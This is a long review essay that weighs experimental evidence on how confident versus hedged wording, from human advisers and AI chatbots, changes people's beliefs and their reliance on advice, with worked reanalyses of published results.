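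In one experiment, 111 people chose between two articles, one of which would take longer to read for the same pay. A comment, supposedly from an earlier participant, recommended the longer one. When the comment read "This will be a great article", 63 percent chose that article. The share was the same with "I believe this will be a great article", but fell to 20 percent with "I guess". With only about 37 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a 20-point effect of "I believe" in either direction, but the drop with "I guess" is much too large to dismiss as chance.

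The effect of a hedge also depends on whether the speaker presents the doubt as their own. In an experiment with 400 people, "I'd argue this would be an excellent blender" (or whichever product the participant was most likely to buy) scored 5.09 on a seven-point scale of persuasion, compared with 4.73 for "Arguably, this would be an excellent blender". "It feels to me like" scored 4.56, compared with 4.00 for "It feels like". Oba and Berger argue that speakers seem more confident when they present a claim as their own view, and in their data this perceived confidence accounted for the effect.

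Confident wording seems to add more when the listener already thinks the speaker knows the subject. Oba and Berger asked 527 people to imagine hearing that a used car was "almost certainly" in good shape, or that "it feels like" it was. From a trusted mechanic, the stronger wording scored 4.88 and the weaker 4.53. From someone who didn't know much about cars, the scores were 3.64 and 3.68. This is the two-by-two design with two kinds of people in place of an AI and a person, and the interaction is (4.88 − 4.53) − (3.64 − 3.68) = 0.39 points, which was only just statistically significant. In a similar test with restaurant servers, "I feel like" scored 0.84 points higher than "It feels like" when the server was experienced and 0.33 points higher when the server was new. Both tests measured ratings of imagined purchases, not changes in belief.

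### An unsure adviser and an uncertain forecast

An adviser can express uncertainty by saying "I'm not sure who will win" or by giving a probability, such as "the home team has a 60 percent chance". Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, distinguished between the two in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a range or a probability, or who said that one outcome was "more likely" than another. When they had to choose between two advisers, they more often picked the one whose advice was uncertain. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* notes, however, that participants disliked it when an adviser who otherwise seemed confident added "probably".

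Those were mostly judgements of the advice or the adviser. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied…*, measured whether people followed the advice. In 12 studies with 17,615 participants, people made a forecast, usually about a sports game, and then saw an adviser's best guess. Some also saw a range, such as a 75 percent chance that two football teams would score between 30 and 60 points in total, with 45 as the best guess. Most participants then chose to submit either their own number or the adviser's, and accurate forecasts earned a bonus. In all but one study, people followed the advice more often when it included the range, although the difference was not always significant.

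Unlike "I'm not sure," a range may make the adviser more believable to anyone who knows that games are unpredictable, and it lets people check their own guesses. Someone who predicted 70 points, for example, can see that the adviser considers this unlikely. Most of the advisers in these studies were statistical models, and only two of the 12 studies used a human adviser, so this evidence is a weaker benchmark for human speakers than its size suggests. However, Gaertig and Simmons cite research on human experts that points the same way. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found no sign that people trust a scientific source less when it gives a numerical range, and Joslyn and LeClerc (2016) found that people trusted climate projections more when these came with a 90 percent confidence interval.

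All of these forecasts concerned things that nobody could know exactly. Giving a range shows expertise when the subject is next year's temperature, but not when it is a fact the speaker could have looked up, such as the number of Great Lakes. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people inclined to reflective thinking saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, but this tendency disappeared when the situation was highly certain. Price and Stone had found something close to the opposite, that students who enjoy thinking hard preferred the overconfident adviser more strongly than other students did. Enjoying thought and being reflective are different traits, but these conflicting results are a reason not to assume that thoughtful readers are immune to the confidence heuristic.

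### What to expect from an AI adviser

If people treat a chatbot as they treat a human adviser, confident wording should change their beliefs most when the answer is difficult or expensive to check, and should also make them less likely to check it. "I guess" should reduce the chatbot's persuasiveness far more than "I believe", and a numerical range for something truly uncertain should reduce it little or not at all. The results with the mechanic and the server suggest that the choice between confident and hedged wording should matter most to readers who consider the chatbot an expert. That prediction could fail if readers assume that a machine is certain whatever words it uses.

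A chatbot also has less at stake than a person. A doctor or colleague who is confidently wrong may lose the listener's trust for years, and fear of this gives people a reason to hedge when in doubt, which is part of why human confidence is informative. A chatbot has no career to protect, although the company behind it has a reputation to protect, so its confidence is a good sign of accuracy only if its developers have made it well calibrated. Readers who apply the confidence heuristic to chatbots may wrongly assume that the same deterrent applies.

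Text also lacks the voice and posture that let some people express overconfidence without being punished for it. This probably doesn't weaken the effect of confidence much. Sah's advisers persuaded people in writing alone, and Van Swol and Sniezek (2005) found that written statements of confidence had the most influence even when adviser and listener met face to face. But when a chatbot writes "undoubtedly", the claim of certainty can't be denied later, and people punish that kind of overconfidence when they discover it.

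People may not often notice errors in AI advice. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) describes an experiment from early 2024 in which 200 Americans planned events such as a camping trip. The researchers offered them advice written by GPT-4, after deleting an important step from it. Participants saw a warning that AI systems can make mistakes, and the most complete plan for each event won $10. Those who took the advice wrote more detailed plans but failed to check it thoroughly and missed key information. The advice for each event varied only in layout, so the experiment cannot show whether more tentative wording would have made participants check more closely.

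## Confident and hedged statements by AI

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of how an AI's wording changes beliefs. Each of its 304 American participants judged 24 claims. Half were factual, and participants used a slider to rate from 0 to 100 how likely each was to be true. The rest were opinions from a Reddit debating forum, and participants rated how much they agreed. They could not leave the slider at 50, so they had to lean one way or the other. They then read an AI's response to the claim and rated the claim again, with their first rating still marked on the slider.

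A language model wrote six versions of each response. Brief versions gave one fact and one source, and detailed versions gave at least two of each, plus statistics. The model wrote both kinds in hedged ("I'm not sure", "might"), plain and emphatic ("undoubtedly", "I can confidently say") wording.

Wu and colleagues calculated two measures of change. They subtracted 50 from each rating, so that *x* is positive when a participant leans towards the claim and negative when they lean against it. They set *a* to 1 if the AI supported the claim and to −1 if it opposed it:

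belief shift = *a* × (*x* after − *x* before)

belief switch = 1 if (*x* after × *x* before) < 0, otherwise 0

Belief shift is how far a participant moved towards the AI's position, and is negative if they moved away. Belief switch records whether they changed sides. Both are calculated from scores measured relative to the midpoint of 50. For example, if the AI supports a claim, a participant who goes from 40 to 65 has a belief shift of 15 − (−10) = 25, and has also switched sides, because −10 × 15 is negative. A participant who goes from 60 to 85 has the same belief shift but hasn't switched, because they were already on the AI's side.

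These are the results for the three kinds of wording:

| Wording | Average belief shift | Moved away from the AI | Influence participants felt (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 | 22.7% | 56.7 |
| Plain | 15.6 | 17.6% | 63.1 |
| Emphatic | 13.2 | 17.5% | 61.9 |

Hedged wording shifted people about a third less on average than plain wording did. Plain and emphatic wording both shifted people significantly more than hedged wording, but only plain wording made them significantly more likely to switch sides, roughly doubling the odds.

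The paper's text gives 45.1 percent as the rate at which people moved away from an emphatic AI, which must be a mistake. The paper's table lists 425 such cases out of about 304 × 24 ÷ 3 = 2,432 emphatic responses, or 17.5 percent. The same calculation reproduces the published figures for hedged and plain wording. People moved away from the AI's position slightly more often after hedged wording than after emphatic or plain wording, so emphatic wording did not drive them away.

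### Plain wording already sounds certain

Wu and colleagues conclude that a moderately confident tone persuades best, but their "medium confidence" responses stated the answer plainly, without hedges. Nobody in this experiment read a mild hedge such as "probably", so the results cannot show how persuasive one would be.

It is also uncertain whether plain wording works better than emphatic wording. Wu and colleagues compared each with hedged wording but did not compare the two directly. By a rough calculation from their standard errors, plain wording led by 2.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 4.7. Wu and colleagues suggest that very assertive language may put people off. Another possibility is that readers already take a plain statement from an AI as certain.

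Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern with a simpler task in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They showed 25 people trivia questions about capital cities and only the first words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's…" or "I'm certain it's…". Participants decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on emphatic answers nearly 90 percent of the time and on hedged ones about 10 percent of the time. They relied on answers with plain openings, such as "The answer is…", as often as on emphatic ones.

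The effect of hedging is much larger here than in Wu's experiment, probably because participants had no other information to judge by. They never saw the answer, and they could always look it up. Wu's participants saw a fact and a source, and even the hedged responses moved them by more than 10 points. One hedged response about the 2016 Olympics read, "I believe it might be Rio de Janeiro, Brazil", and cited the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which a reader could reasonably believe despite the hedge.

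Detail mattered about as much as wording in Wu's experiment, with detailed responses moving people about 3.7 points further than brief ones. Hedging did not seem to work by making responses harder to understand. Participants misread which side the AI was on in about a tenth of cases, at similar rates for all three kinds of wording.

*Confronting verbalized uncertainty* (Xu, Song and Lee, 2025) compared high, medium and low uncertainty in a language model's advice. Medium uncertainty produced the best results on every measure, including trust, satisfaction and task performance. But Song's summary describes that level as "expressed in plain text", so the advice may have been plainly worded rather than mildly hedged. The pattern held whether the model was more or less accurate, but this doesn't show that people rejected more of its wrong answers than of its right ones.

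Wu's experiment had no human source, so it fills only the AI row of the two-by-two table. The AI was always right about the factual claims, although participants didn't know this, so the more they trusted it, the more accurate they became. The share on the correct side rose from 63 to 80 percent. Participants never saw an emphatic answer that was wrong, which might have persuaded them just as well.

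### Relying less and relying better

If an assistant began every answer with "I'm not sure", people would rely on it less, but they would reject right answers as well as wrong ones. Hedging improves reliance only if people reject more of the wrong answers without rejecting too many of the right ones. To test this, researchers need an AI that is sometimes wrong.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested a fictional AI search assistant that was wrong half the time. In September 2023, they asked 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw the assistant's answers, which the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Bing chatbot. One group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", on half of the answers. Another saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems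 like", on half of them. The third saw the answers without hedges, and the fourth saw no AI answers. Each hedge replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" and the rest of the answer stayed the same, so the experiment isolates the effect of wording.

These are the shares of answers that participants accepted in the two groups that saw hedges:

| Type of hedge | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedged | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedged |
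|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure" | 92.2% | 89.2% | 56.4% | 48.0% |
| "It's not clear" | 94.8% | 83.1% | 67.2% | 52.0% |

Both first-person and impersonal hedges reduced acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones. First-person hedges reduced acceptance by 8.4 points for wrong answers and 3.0 points for right ones, while impersonal hedges reduced it by 15.2 and 11.7 points. This comparison comes from an exploratory analysis with only four questions of each kind.

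The hedges may have been less selective than these figures suggest. Almost everyone accepted the right answers, leaving fewer undecided people for a hedge to sway. One way to allow for this is to compare odds, meaning the share who accepted an answer divided by the share who didn't. In the first-person group, the odds of accepting an answer fell by about 30 percent whether it was right or wrong. In the impersonal group, they fell by 73 percent for right answers and 47 percent for wrong ones. Hedging seems to have made people warier of the AI in general without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

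Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so participants could not use a hedge to tell whether an answer was wrong. A hedge could only help by making them think again or look elsewhere.

Whether this kind of hedging is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. If a share *w* of its answers are wrong, adding a first-person hedge changes people's accuracy, in percentage points, by:

8.4*w* − 3.0(1 − *w*)

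That is a gain of 2.7 points for an AI that is wrong half the time, but a loss of 1.9 points for one that is wrong a tenth of the time. The hedge helps only when more than about 26 percent of answers are wrong, and the impersonal hedge only when more than about 43 percent are. These thresholds are imprecise, and people might react differently to hedges from a more accurate AI. Still, a hedge that helped users of a 2023 chatbot may not help users of today's models, which make fewer mistakes. An AI that hedged only its wrong answers would avoid the loss.

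Hedged wrong answers from the AI still misled people. On the four questions the AI answered wrongly, participants with no AI were wrong 35 percent of the time. The error rate was 48 percent for participants who saw the wrong answer with a first-person hedge, and 67 percent for those who saw no hedges at all in the experiment.

### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges reduce reliance on AI more than impersonal ones. Over all eight questions, participants agreed with the AI 80.9 percent of the time in the group that saw no hedges, 77.6 percent in the group that saw impersonal hedges and 74.8 percent in the group that saw first-person hedges. Only the first-person group differed significantly from the group without hedges. But the first-person and impersonal groups did not differ significantly from each other, so it is unclear which kind of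 hedge reduces reliance more.

The impersonal hedge appears to have a larger effect when hedged and unhedged answers are compared within each group. Agreement was 13.8 points lower when the AI used an impersonal hedge and 6.1 points lower when it used a first-person hedge, though the second difference was not statistically significant. People who saw first-person hedges on some answers may also have become more cautious about the unhedged answers, which would shrink the difference within that group.

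Participants were less willing to use the system when it hedged in the first person. On a five-point scale, their willingness averaged 2.91 after first-person hedges, 3.36 after impersonal ones and 3.25 with no hedges. About 21 percent of the first-person group attributed the doubt to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7 percent of the impersonal group, who more often blamed conflicting information or a difficult question.

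Oba and Berger's finding that "I'd argue" persuades people more than "Arguably" is compatible with this result, though it seems to point the other way. "I'm not sure" also ties the sentence to the speaker, but it expresses the speaker's doubt. The first person may strengthen whichever message it comes with, so knowing that a hedge starts with "I" is not enough to predict its effect.

### Does a hedge make people check?

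Random hedges can improve accuracy if they send people to a better source. In the first-person group, participants said they had searched the internet for 34 percent of hedged answers and 23 percent of the others. The impersonal hedge had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. However, recorded clicks on the links in the AI's answers did not increase in the first-person group when the AI hedged. Participants may have searched elsewhere or remembered searching more often than they did.

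Showing an AI's uncertainty can also lead people to check its answers less. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment that showed a language model's uncertainty at different levels of an answer. When the display marked individual tokens (words or parts of words), people agreed with the AI more often. When it marked relations within the answer, people did not agree more often, but they clicked fewer links, ran fewer web searches, and said they relied on the AI more. They may have felt that the system had already done the checking for them.

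A hedge can also affect people's confidence in themselves, which AI advice tends to raise. When Colombatto and colleagues gave planning advice to a random selection of 300 people, the recipients became more confident in both the AI and their own planning. But Kim's participants were slightly less sure of their final answers when the AI had hedged. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* reports a similar drop when the uncertainty applied to the whole answer, but not when it applied to single tokens. People who are less sure of an answer have more reason to check it, if they can.

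### When people cannot easily check

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested confidence labels by having 184 participants attempt 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After each attempt, participants saw a simulated AI's answer with a note that the system was "highly", "moderately" or "slightly" confident, and could change their own. The AI answered ten of the puzzles correctly.

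The label was accurate for eight puzzles, showing high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. It was misleading for seven, showing high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one. The other five had the middle label. The share of correct answers rose by 20 percentage points after advice with an accurate label and by 2 points after advice with a misleading one.

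The researchers also measured two opposite mistakes. One is to abandon a correct answer because the AI suggests a wrong one, which they call automation bias. The other is to keep a wrong answer when the AI suggests the right one, which they call conservatism bias. For each, they calculated an odds ratio, which is above 1 if people made the mistake more often than they avoided it:

| AI's stated confidence | Abandoning a correct answer | Keeping a wrong answer |
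|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Moderate | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 |

People who started with the correct answer usually kept it, even when the AI was highly confident and wrong. When the AI's wrong answer was labelled low-confidence, the ratio of people who switched to people who kept their answer fell to less than a third of its high-confidence level. Most people who started with a wrong answer accepted the right one when the AI gave it with high confidence, but most rejected it when the AI gave it with low confidence. This made the ratio of rejections to acceptances eleven times higher. By this measure, the low-confidence label discouraged people from taking good advice more than it protected them from bad advice.

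This result is less favorable to hedging than Kim's, and the difference may come from what participants could do when they doubted the AI. Kim's participants could search for a medical answer, and those without an AI got 74 percent of the questions right. In an earlier test by Fregosi and colleagues, people solved only about 26 percent of the puzzles unaided, so for most participants, rejecting the AI meant going back to an answer that was probably wrong. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order within each condition, so some of the gap may reflect how hard those puzzles were.

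Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when the labels were misleading, since they rated advice with accurate labels as slightly more useful. The results don't require this, because people who always follow confident advice and ignore unconfident advice will do well when the labels are accurate and badly when they are not.

### Knowing that an answer is doubtful

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 participants how likely answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini and Google's PaLM 2 were to be right. The researchers also recorded the probability that each model internally assigned to its answer, which the participants never saw.

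Researchers measured how well people could tell AI models' right answers from their wrong ones. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.59 or 0.60, and on the multiple-choice questions they also overestimated how often the models were right.

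In a further set of experiments, each answer described the model as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and people gave higher ratings at each step up. The length of the explanation had a separate effect. People trusted the same answer more with a short explanation than with none, and more still with a long one. With GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. People were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (a score of 0.54) than with none (0.57).

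An AI can therefore gain credibility from a long answer, even without words like "undoubtedly". This affects comparisons between chatbots and people because chatbots often write more. Comparing hedged and confident answers is also difficult because expressing doubt can change an explanation's content. In one of Steyvers's examples, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that stick together after a collision have the same velocity. When the researchers told it to be unsure, it added that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is false. A reader who trusted that answer less could have been reacting to the hedge or to the error.

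Steyvers and colleagues then looked at what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the ratings of answers where the two agreed, such as answers worded "I am not sure" when the internal probability was low. In this subset, people's ratings were closer to the models' real accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In announcing the study, UC Irvine (2025) said that uncertainty phrasing can help users gauge accuracy.

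However, matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most had no special knowledge of the subjects, which included professional-level topics, so an accurate hedge could help them see that an answer was doubtful but not find a better one. Across these experiments, they chose the AI's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the AI's answer would have been right 39 percent of the time.

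### Learning how far to trust an AI's confidence

People who use the same assistant every day can learn whether its confident answers are more likely to be right. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a game of 50 trivia questions, recruiting 25 people for each version. This time, participants saw the AI's whole answer and found out afterwards whether they had made the right choice. They won a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing if they chose to look the answer up.

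In one version, every confident answer was right and every hedged answer was wrong. Participants relied on 94 percent of confident answers and 7 percent of hedged ones in the early rounds. After 20 rounds, the figures were about 99 and 1 percent. Hedging reduced reliance on wrong answers without reducing reliance on right ones, but only because the AI never hedged a right answer.

In an overconfident version, the AI gave five wrong answers confidently during the first 20 rounds and then made no more such mistakes. Participants made the right choice 76 percent of the time in those early rounds and 86 percent afterwards. In an underconfident version, the AI instead hedged on five right answers, and participants chose correctly 66 percent of the time at first and 98 percent afterwards. They seem to have regained trust in the AI faster after misplaced doubt than after misplaced certainty. However,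 the groups were small, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove careless ones, so the exact figures may not be reliable.

Zhou and colleagues call the people in the overconfident version overreliant because they relied on 81 percent of the confident answers in the early rounds, although only 66 percent of those answers were right. But under the scoring rule, relying on an answer that has a 66 percent chance of being right earns 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 points on average, and looking it up earns nothing. A player who could judge only by the wording should therefore have relied on every confident answer. People can reasonably rely on an AI more often than it is right, and whether they rely too much depends on the consequences of a mistake.

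Real advisers are rarely as easy to read as the one in Zhou's perfect version. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, had 89 people estimate the direction in which a cloud of dots was moving and state how confident they were. An artificial adviser then gave its own estimate and confidence, and participants made a final choice. Over the experiment, they worked with seven advisers, most of them for 54 rounds or so each:

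| Adviser | How it differed from the participant |
|---|---|
| Two with different accuracy | Right 20 percentage points more or less often |
| Two with different confidence | 20 points more or less confident on average, but equally accurate |
| Two with different self-knowledge | Confidence that followed accuracy closely, or not at all |
| One double | No difference |

This design separates how confident an adviser is from how informative its confidence is. The adviser whose confidence tracked its accuracy was no more confident on average than the one whose confidence was unrelated to its accuracy, but a listener could learn much more from its confidence.

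Participants adjusted to the different advisers, and the advice generally made them more accurate. But they gained much less than a statistical model that made the best use of the same information. They gave too much weight to their own judgement and often failed to apply what they knew about an adviser to the case at hand. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) compares this to admitting that an expert knows more in general but deciding, a little too often, that this case is an exception. The problem remained in a second experiment, in which the researchers explicitly told participants how good they and each adviser were.

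The losses were largest with the best advisers. Participants in Zhou's game knew little about the capitals and had no estimates of their own to defend, so they could easily follow the AI's wording. Zonca's participants had already committed to an answer, as people often have when they ask a chatbot for a second opinion. Such people would probably underuse even the most informative hedges from an assistant.

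## Comparing the effect of confidence across AI and human sources

Most experiments on confident advice use either human or AI advisers, so they can't compare the two directly. Colombatto and Fleming directly compared how confident people thought a machine and a person were. Participants judged the machine to be more confident, although the two behaved identically.

In the first of their seven experiments, 113 participants looked at pairs of noisy images and picked the one that contained a faint striped pattern. They then watched another agent do the same task and rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after each choice. The agent was supposedly another participant for half of the choices and a robot for the other half. In fact, the same procedure generated both agents' choices and response times from the data of people who had done the task earlier.

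Participants gave the robot an average rating of 54.18 and the person 45.65. They also thought an agent was surer when it was right (55.31) than when it was wrong (44.59), so calling the agent a robot made nearly as much difference as its getting the answer right. Four of the later experiments repeated the comparison with changes:

| Experiment | Task and agents | Machine | Person | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
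| 1 | Find the pattern; a robot or a person | 54.2 | 45.7 | 8.5 |
| 2 | The same, but both agents respond quickly and evenly | 64.2 | 52.1 | 12.1 |
| 3 | As in 2, but a "computer algorithm" replaces the robot | 56.8 | 48.0 | 8.8 |
| 4 | Say which of two countries has more (or fewer) people | 63.2 | 59.1 | 4.0 |
| 6 | Name the emotion on a face | 69.9 | 70.3 | −0.4 |

The fourth experiment is the closest to what people ask chatbots. Its gap was about half the size of the gap in the first experiment and, with 59 participants, only just statistically significant. Readers may therefore assume only slightly more confidence from a machine than from a person for a claim like the one about Lake Baikal.

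The emotion task produced no overall difference, but participants gave a higher rating to whichever agent they watched second. The algorithm scored 71.00 against the person's 67.42 when it came second, and the person scored 73.19 against the algorithm's 68.86 when the order was reversed. Colombatto and Fleming suggest that some participants lost faith in the human after seeing odd choices, which several of them mentioned afterwards. A simpler explanation is that ratings drifted upwards as the experiment went on.

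### Why people think a machine is sure

The seventh experiment tested whether people think an agent is confident because they expect it to be accurate. Its 57 participants watched two algorithms do the pattern task and learned after each choice whether it was right. One algorithm was right 79 percent of the time and the other 54 percent. In a second phase, participants got no feedback and rated each algorithm's confidence. Both algorithms were now right 65 percent of the time, but the average confidence rating was 58.88 for the one with the better record and 55.13 for the other.

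The two algorithms now behaved identically, so beliefs about accuracy do affect attributed confidence. But a 25-point difference in accuracy produced a difference of less than 4 points in attributed confidence. At that rate, the 8.5-point gap in the first experiment would require participants to think the robot was over 50 points more accurate than the person, which is hardly possible when guessing is right half the time. This estimate is only suggestive, because beliefs held for years may have more influence than those formed over 44 choices. Colombatto and Fleming think a general tendency to see machines as confident also contributes.

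The gap in the first experiment was largest at the start and shrank as participants watched the robot make mistakes, but it never disappeared. It seems to come from an assumption that people already hold and partly give up when they see how the machine performs.

Participants in these experiments saw which option an agent picked and how long it took. None of the agents talked, although HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* describes the machine as a chatbot and blames "smooth-talking AI" in its headline. Participants also never compared identical passages attributed to different sources. A written answer has its own signs of certainty, which might override the reader's assumption about machines or add to it.

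### Taking a machine's advice

Colombatto and Fleming's fifth experiment tested whether people follow an algorithm's advice more readily than a person's. The 52 participants first made their own choice in the pattern task, then saw what another person or an algorithm had chosen and could change their answer. The advice contradicted their choice on 36 percent of trials. They switched on 29.5 percent of those trials, and did so more often when the advice came from the algorithm.

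It is unclear how much more often participants switched after advice from the algorithm. The paper's regression implies that the odds of switching were about four times as high. But the averages the paper gives for the two advisers, 1.87 and 0.45, cannot be percentages. If they are log-odds, the scale used in the regression, participants switched on 87 and 61 percent of disagreements, which does not fit the overall rate of 29.5 percent. The direction of the difference is more believable than its size, because participants also rated the algorithm as more trustworthy and competent.

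The advice was a single word, "left" or "right", with no sign of certainty or doubt. When stated this plainly, advice from the algorithm had more influence than advice from a person. But no one rated the advisers' confidence, so participants may have followed the algorithm because they thought it was accurate, regardless of how confident they thought it was.

They may also have been less sure of themselves. PsyPost's *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence* describes an experiment in which participants changed their answers more often and felt less confident when they believed their partner was a machine, though they performed no worse. Their confidence was a better predictor of whether they would switch than the difficulty of the task or the accuracy of their answer. *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?* found the opposite effect on confidence. People who judged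 Olympic sports events were slightly surer of their own judgements when the information they received was labelled as coming from an AI rather than an expert. Perhaps this is because people compare themselves with a machine partner but see information from a machine as help.

In the pattern task, the adviser gave no reasons, so participants could judge the advice only by its source. That may explain why the machine had an advantage here but not in the experiments on written arguments.

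### What an assumption of certainty could do to wording

When readers already assume a machine is sure, the effect of emphatic wording depends on which wordings an experiment compares, so the prediction that it adds little is only partly right.

Suppose that readers rely on their assumption only when the words give no hint of certainty. A plain statement then leaves them at the levels from the first experiment, about 54 for an AI and 46 for a person. Suppose also that explicit words settle the matter whoever uses them, so that "might" means 30 and "undoubtedly" means 80. The figures for these two words are invented:

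| Attributed confidence | Hedged | Plain | Emphatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 30 | 54 | 80 |
| Person | 30 | 46 | 80 |

Going from plain to emphatic wording adds 26 points for the AI and 34 for the person, so the interaction is −8. Going from hedged to plain wording adds 24 points for the AI and 16 for the person, so the interaction is +8. Going from hedged to emphatic wording adds 50 points for both, so the interaction is zero. The same assumption about machines can therefore make confident wording matter less, more or equally for an AI compared with a person. A study that compares only "confident" and "hedged" messages could find an interaction of +8 or zero, depending on whether its confident version uses "holds" or "undoubtedly holds".

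Wu and colleagues found that an AI's plain answers changed people's beliefs at least as much as its emphatic ones, which gives some support to the top row. The comparison also needs evidence on whether the same is true of a person, and that evidence is missing.

Readers might instead keep their assumption about the source and add the wording to it, so that "undoubtedly" means 80 from a person and 88 from an AI. The AI's number would then be higher by the same amount at every level of confidence, with no interaction between source and confidence. Readers could also think that a machine's certainty rests on calculation and give "undoubtedly" more weight when it comes from one, much as Oba and Berger's participants gave more weight to a strong claim from a mechanic. Or they could have learned that chatbots sound certain about everything, and so give the word less weight from a chatbot than from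 a careful colleague.

A reader can be sure that a chatbot is certain of its answer and still not believe the answer, or even be sure it is wrong. Colombatto and Fleming also distinguish how confident an adviser seems from how confident the observer is in the advice.

### Varying the source and the support for a claim

Several experiments have varied both the source, AI or human, and something close to tone, usually how well the message supports its claim. *AI Claims Authority* (Chen, Dai and Mou, 2026) compared misinformation corrections from a human, an AI or both together, some relying on evidence and others on authority. People found the AI less credible when it relied on authority. This difference was smaller among people who strongly believed in the machine heuristic and among those with more authoritarian personalities.

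Readers have to take a claim on trust when a writer appeals to authority or says "undoubtedly" without giving reasons. If readers treat the two alike, emphatic wording should help an AI less than it helps a person. But the two are only loosely similar, since a writer can cite an authority tentatively or present evidence with complete certainty. Chen and colleagues also measured credibility rather than belief.

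Karabelnicoff and Madsen (2025), in *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?*, tested whether a mention of AI changes how much the quality of an argument matters. They showed 232 office workers four email exchanges in which one employee of a marketing agency asked another for advice. The adviser was either reliable or unreliable, and argued either from data or from personal opinion. People had written all of the emails, but for half of the participants they ended with "(Edited by ChatGPT)". Before and after reading, participants estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the employee who asked was to follow the advice.

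Their estimates rose by 20.9 points more when the adviser was reliable and by 18.7 points more when the argument was strong. The ChatGPT note reduced the rise by 7.2 points. It did not clearly change the effect of the adviser's reliability or the argument's strength, so it seems to have made all the emails less persuasive by a similar amount.

This is weaker evidence of no interaction than it sounds. A rough calculation from the published test statistics gives each of these interactions a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the experiment had a good chance of detecting only interactions of about 7 points or more. An interaction that large would mean that the note changed the effect of a strong argument by more than a third. Participants were also predicting what someone else would do, as in the study of the invented drug Celunova, which Madsen worked on too. The sender was still a colleague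 who had only had help with editing.

*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) crossed the true author of a text with the label on it. These are the average trust scores:

| | Human label | AI label | Cost of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 3.92 | 3.78 | 0.14 |
| Written by a person | 3.67 | 3.56 | 0.11 |

People trusted text written by the AI more than text written by people, but labeling a text as AI-written reduced trust by about the same amount whoever wrote it. If the AI wrote more confidently, as language models often do, this would suggest that confidence increases trust equally under both labels. But the two sets of texts differed in many ways, and the paper's explanation is that the AI's text may have seemed more structured and objective.

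Other work suggests that readers are stricter with an AI. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* found that differences between advice styles were clearest under an AI label, and suggests that the label makes people read more vigilantly. Under that label, participants thought AI-style advice was more likely to mislead than expert-style advice, by 0.47 standard deviations. However, the gap in readability between these two styles was slightly larger under an expert label (0.57) than under an AI label (0.49), so extra vigilance cannot explain all the results. These comparisons were descriptive, and the study was not designed to test them.

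*Label Over Logic?* found the clearest interaction of this kind. A human label raised ratings of fallacious comments far above those under an AI label, but made little difference to ratings of sound ones. If people are more lenient about bad reasoning from a human, they may also be more lenient about unsupported certainty, and an AI might then gain less from sounding sure. However, Lin and Zhang's red AI warning made readers worse at telling true posts from false ones. The results are mixed, and none of these studies varied how sure the writer sounded while keeping the reasons the same.

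### Confident and unsure advisers of both kinds

*Adults more readily trust confident AI and humans*, an April 2026 student poster at the University of Montana, comes closest to the full two-by-two design. In the study, 128 adults watched videos in which a confident informant and an uncertain one gave different answers to the same question. The informants were human for some of the eight questions and AI for the rest. Some participants got questions about invented facts, such as which of two animals "eats blickets", so nobody could know the answer. Others got moral dilemmas, such as which animal should get some medicine.

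Participants found the confident informant more credible whether it was a human or an AI, though the effect was weaker for the moral dilemmas. The poster's abstract reports no difference between the effect of confidence in humans and in AI, but it doesn't give the figures needed to compare the two closely. For instance, if 85 percent of people had sided with the confident AI and 80 percent with the confident human, confidence would have mattered slightly more for the AI, and a study with a sample of 128 could easily fail to detect that difference.

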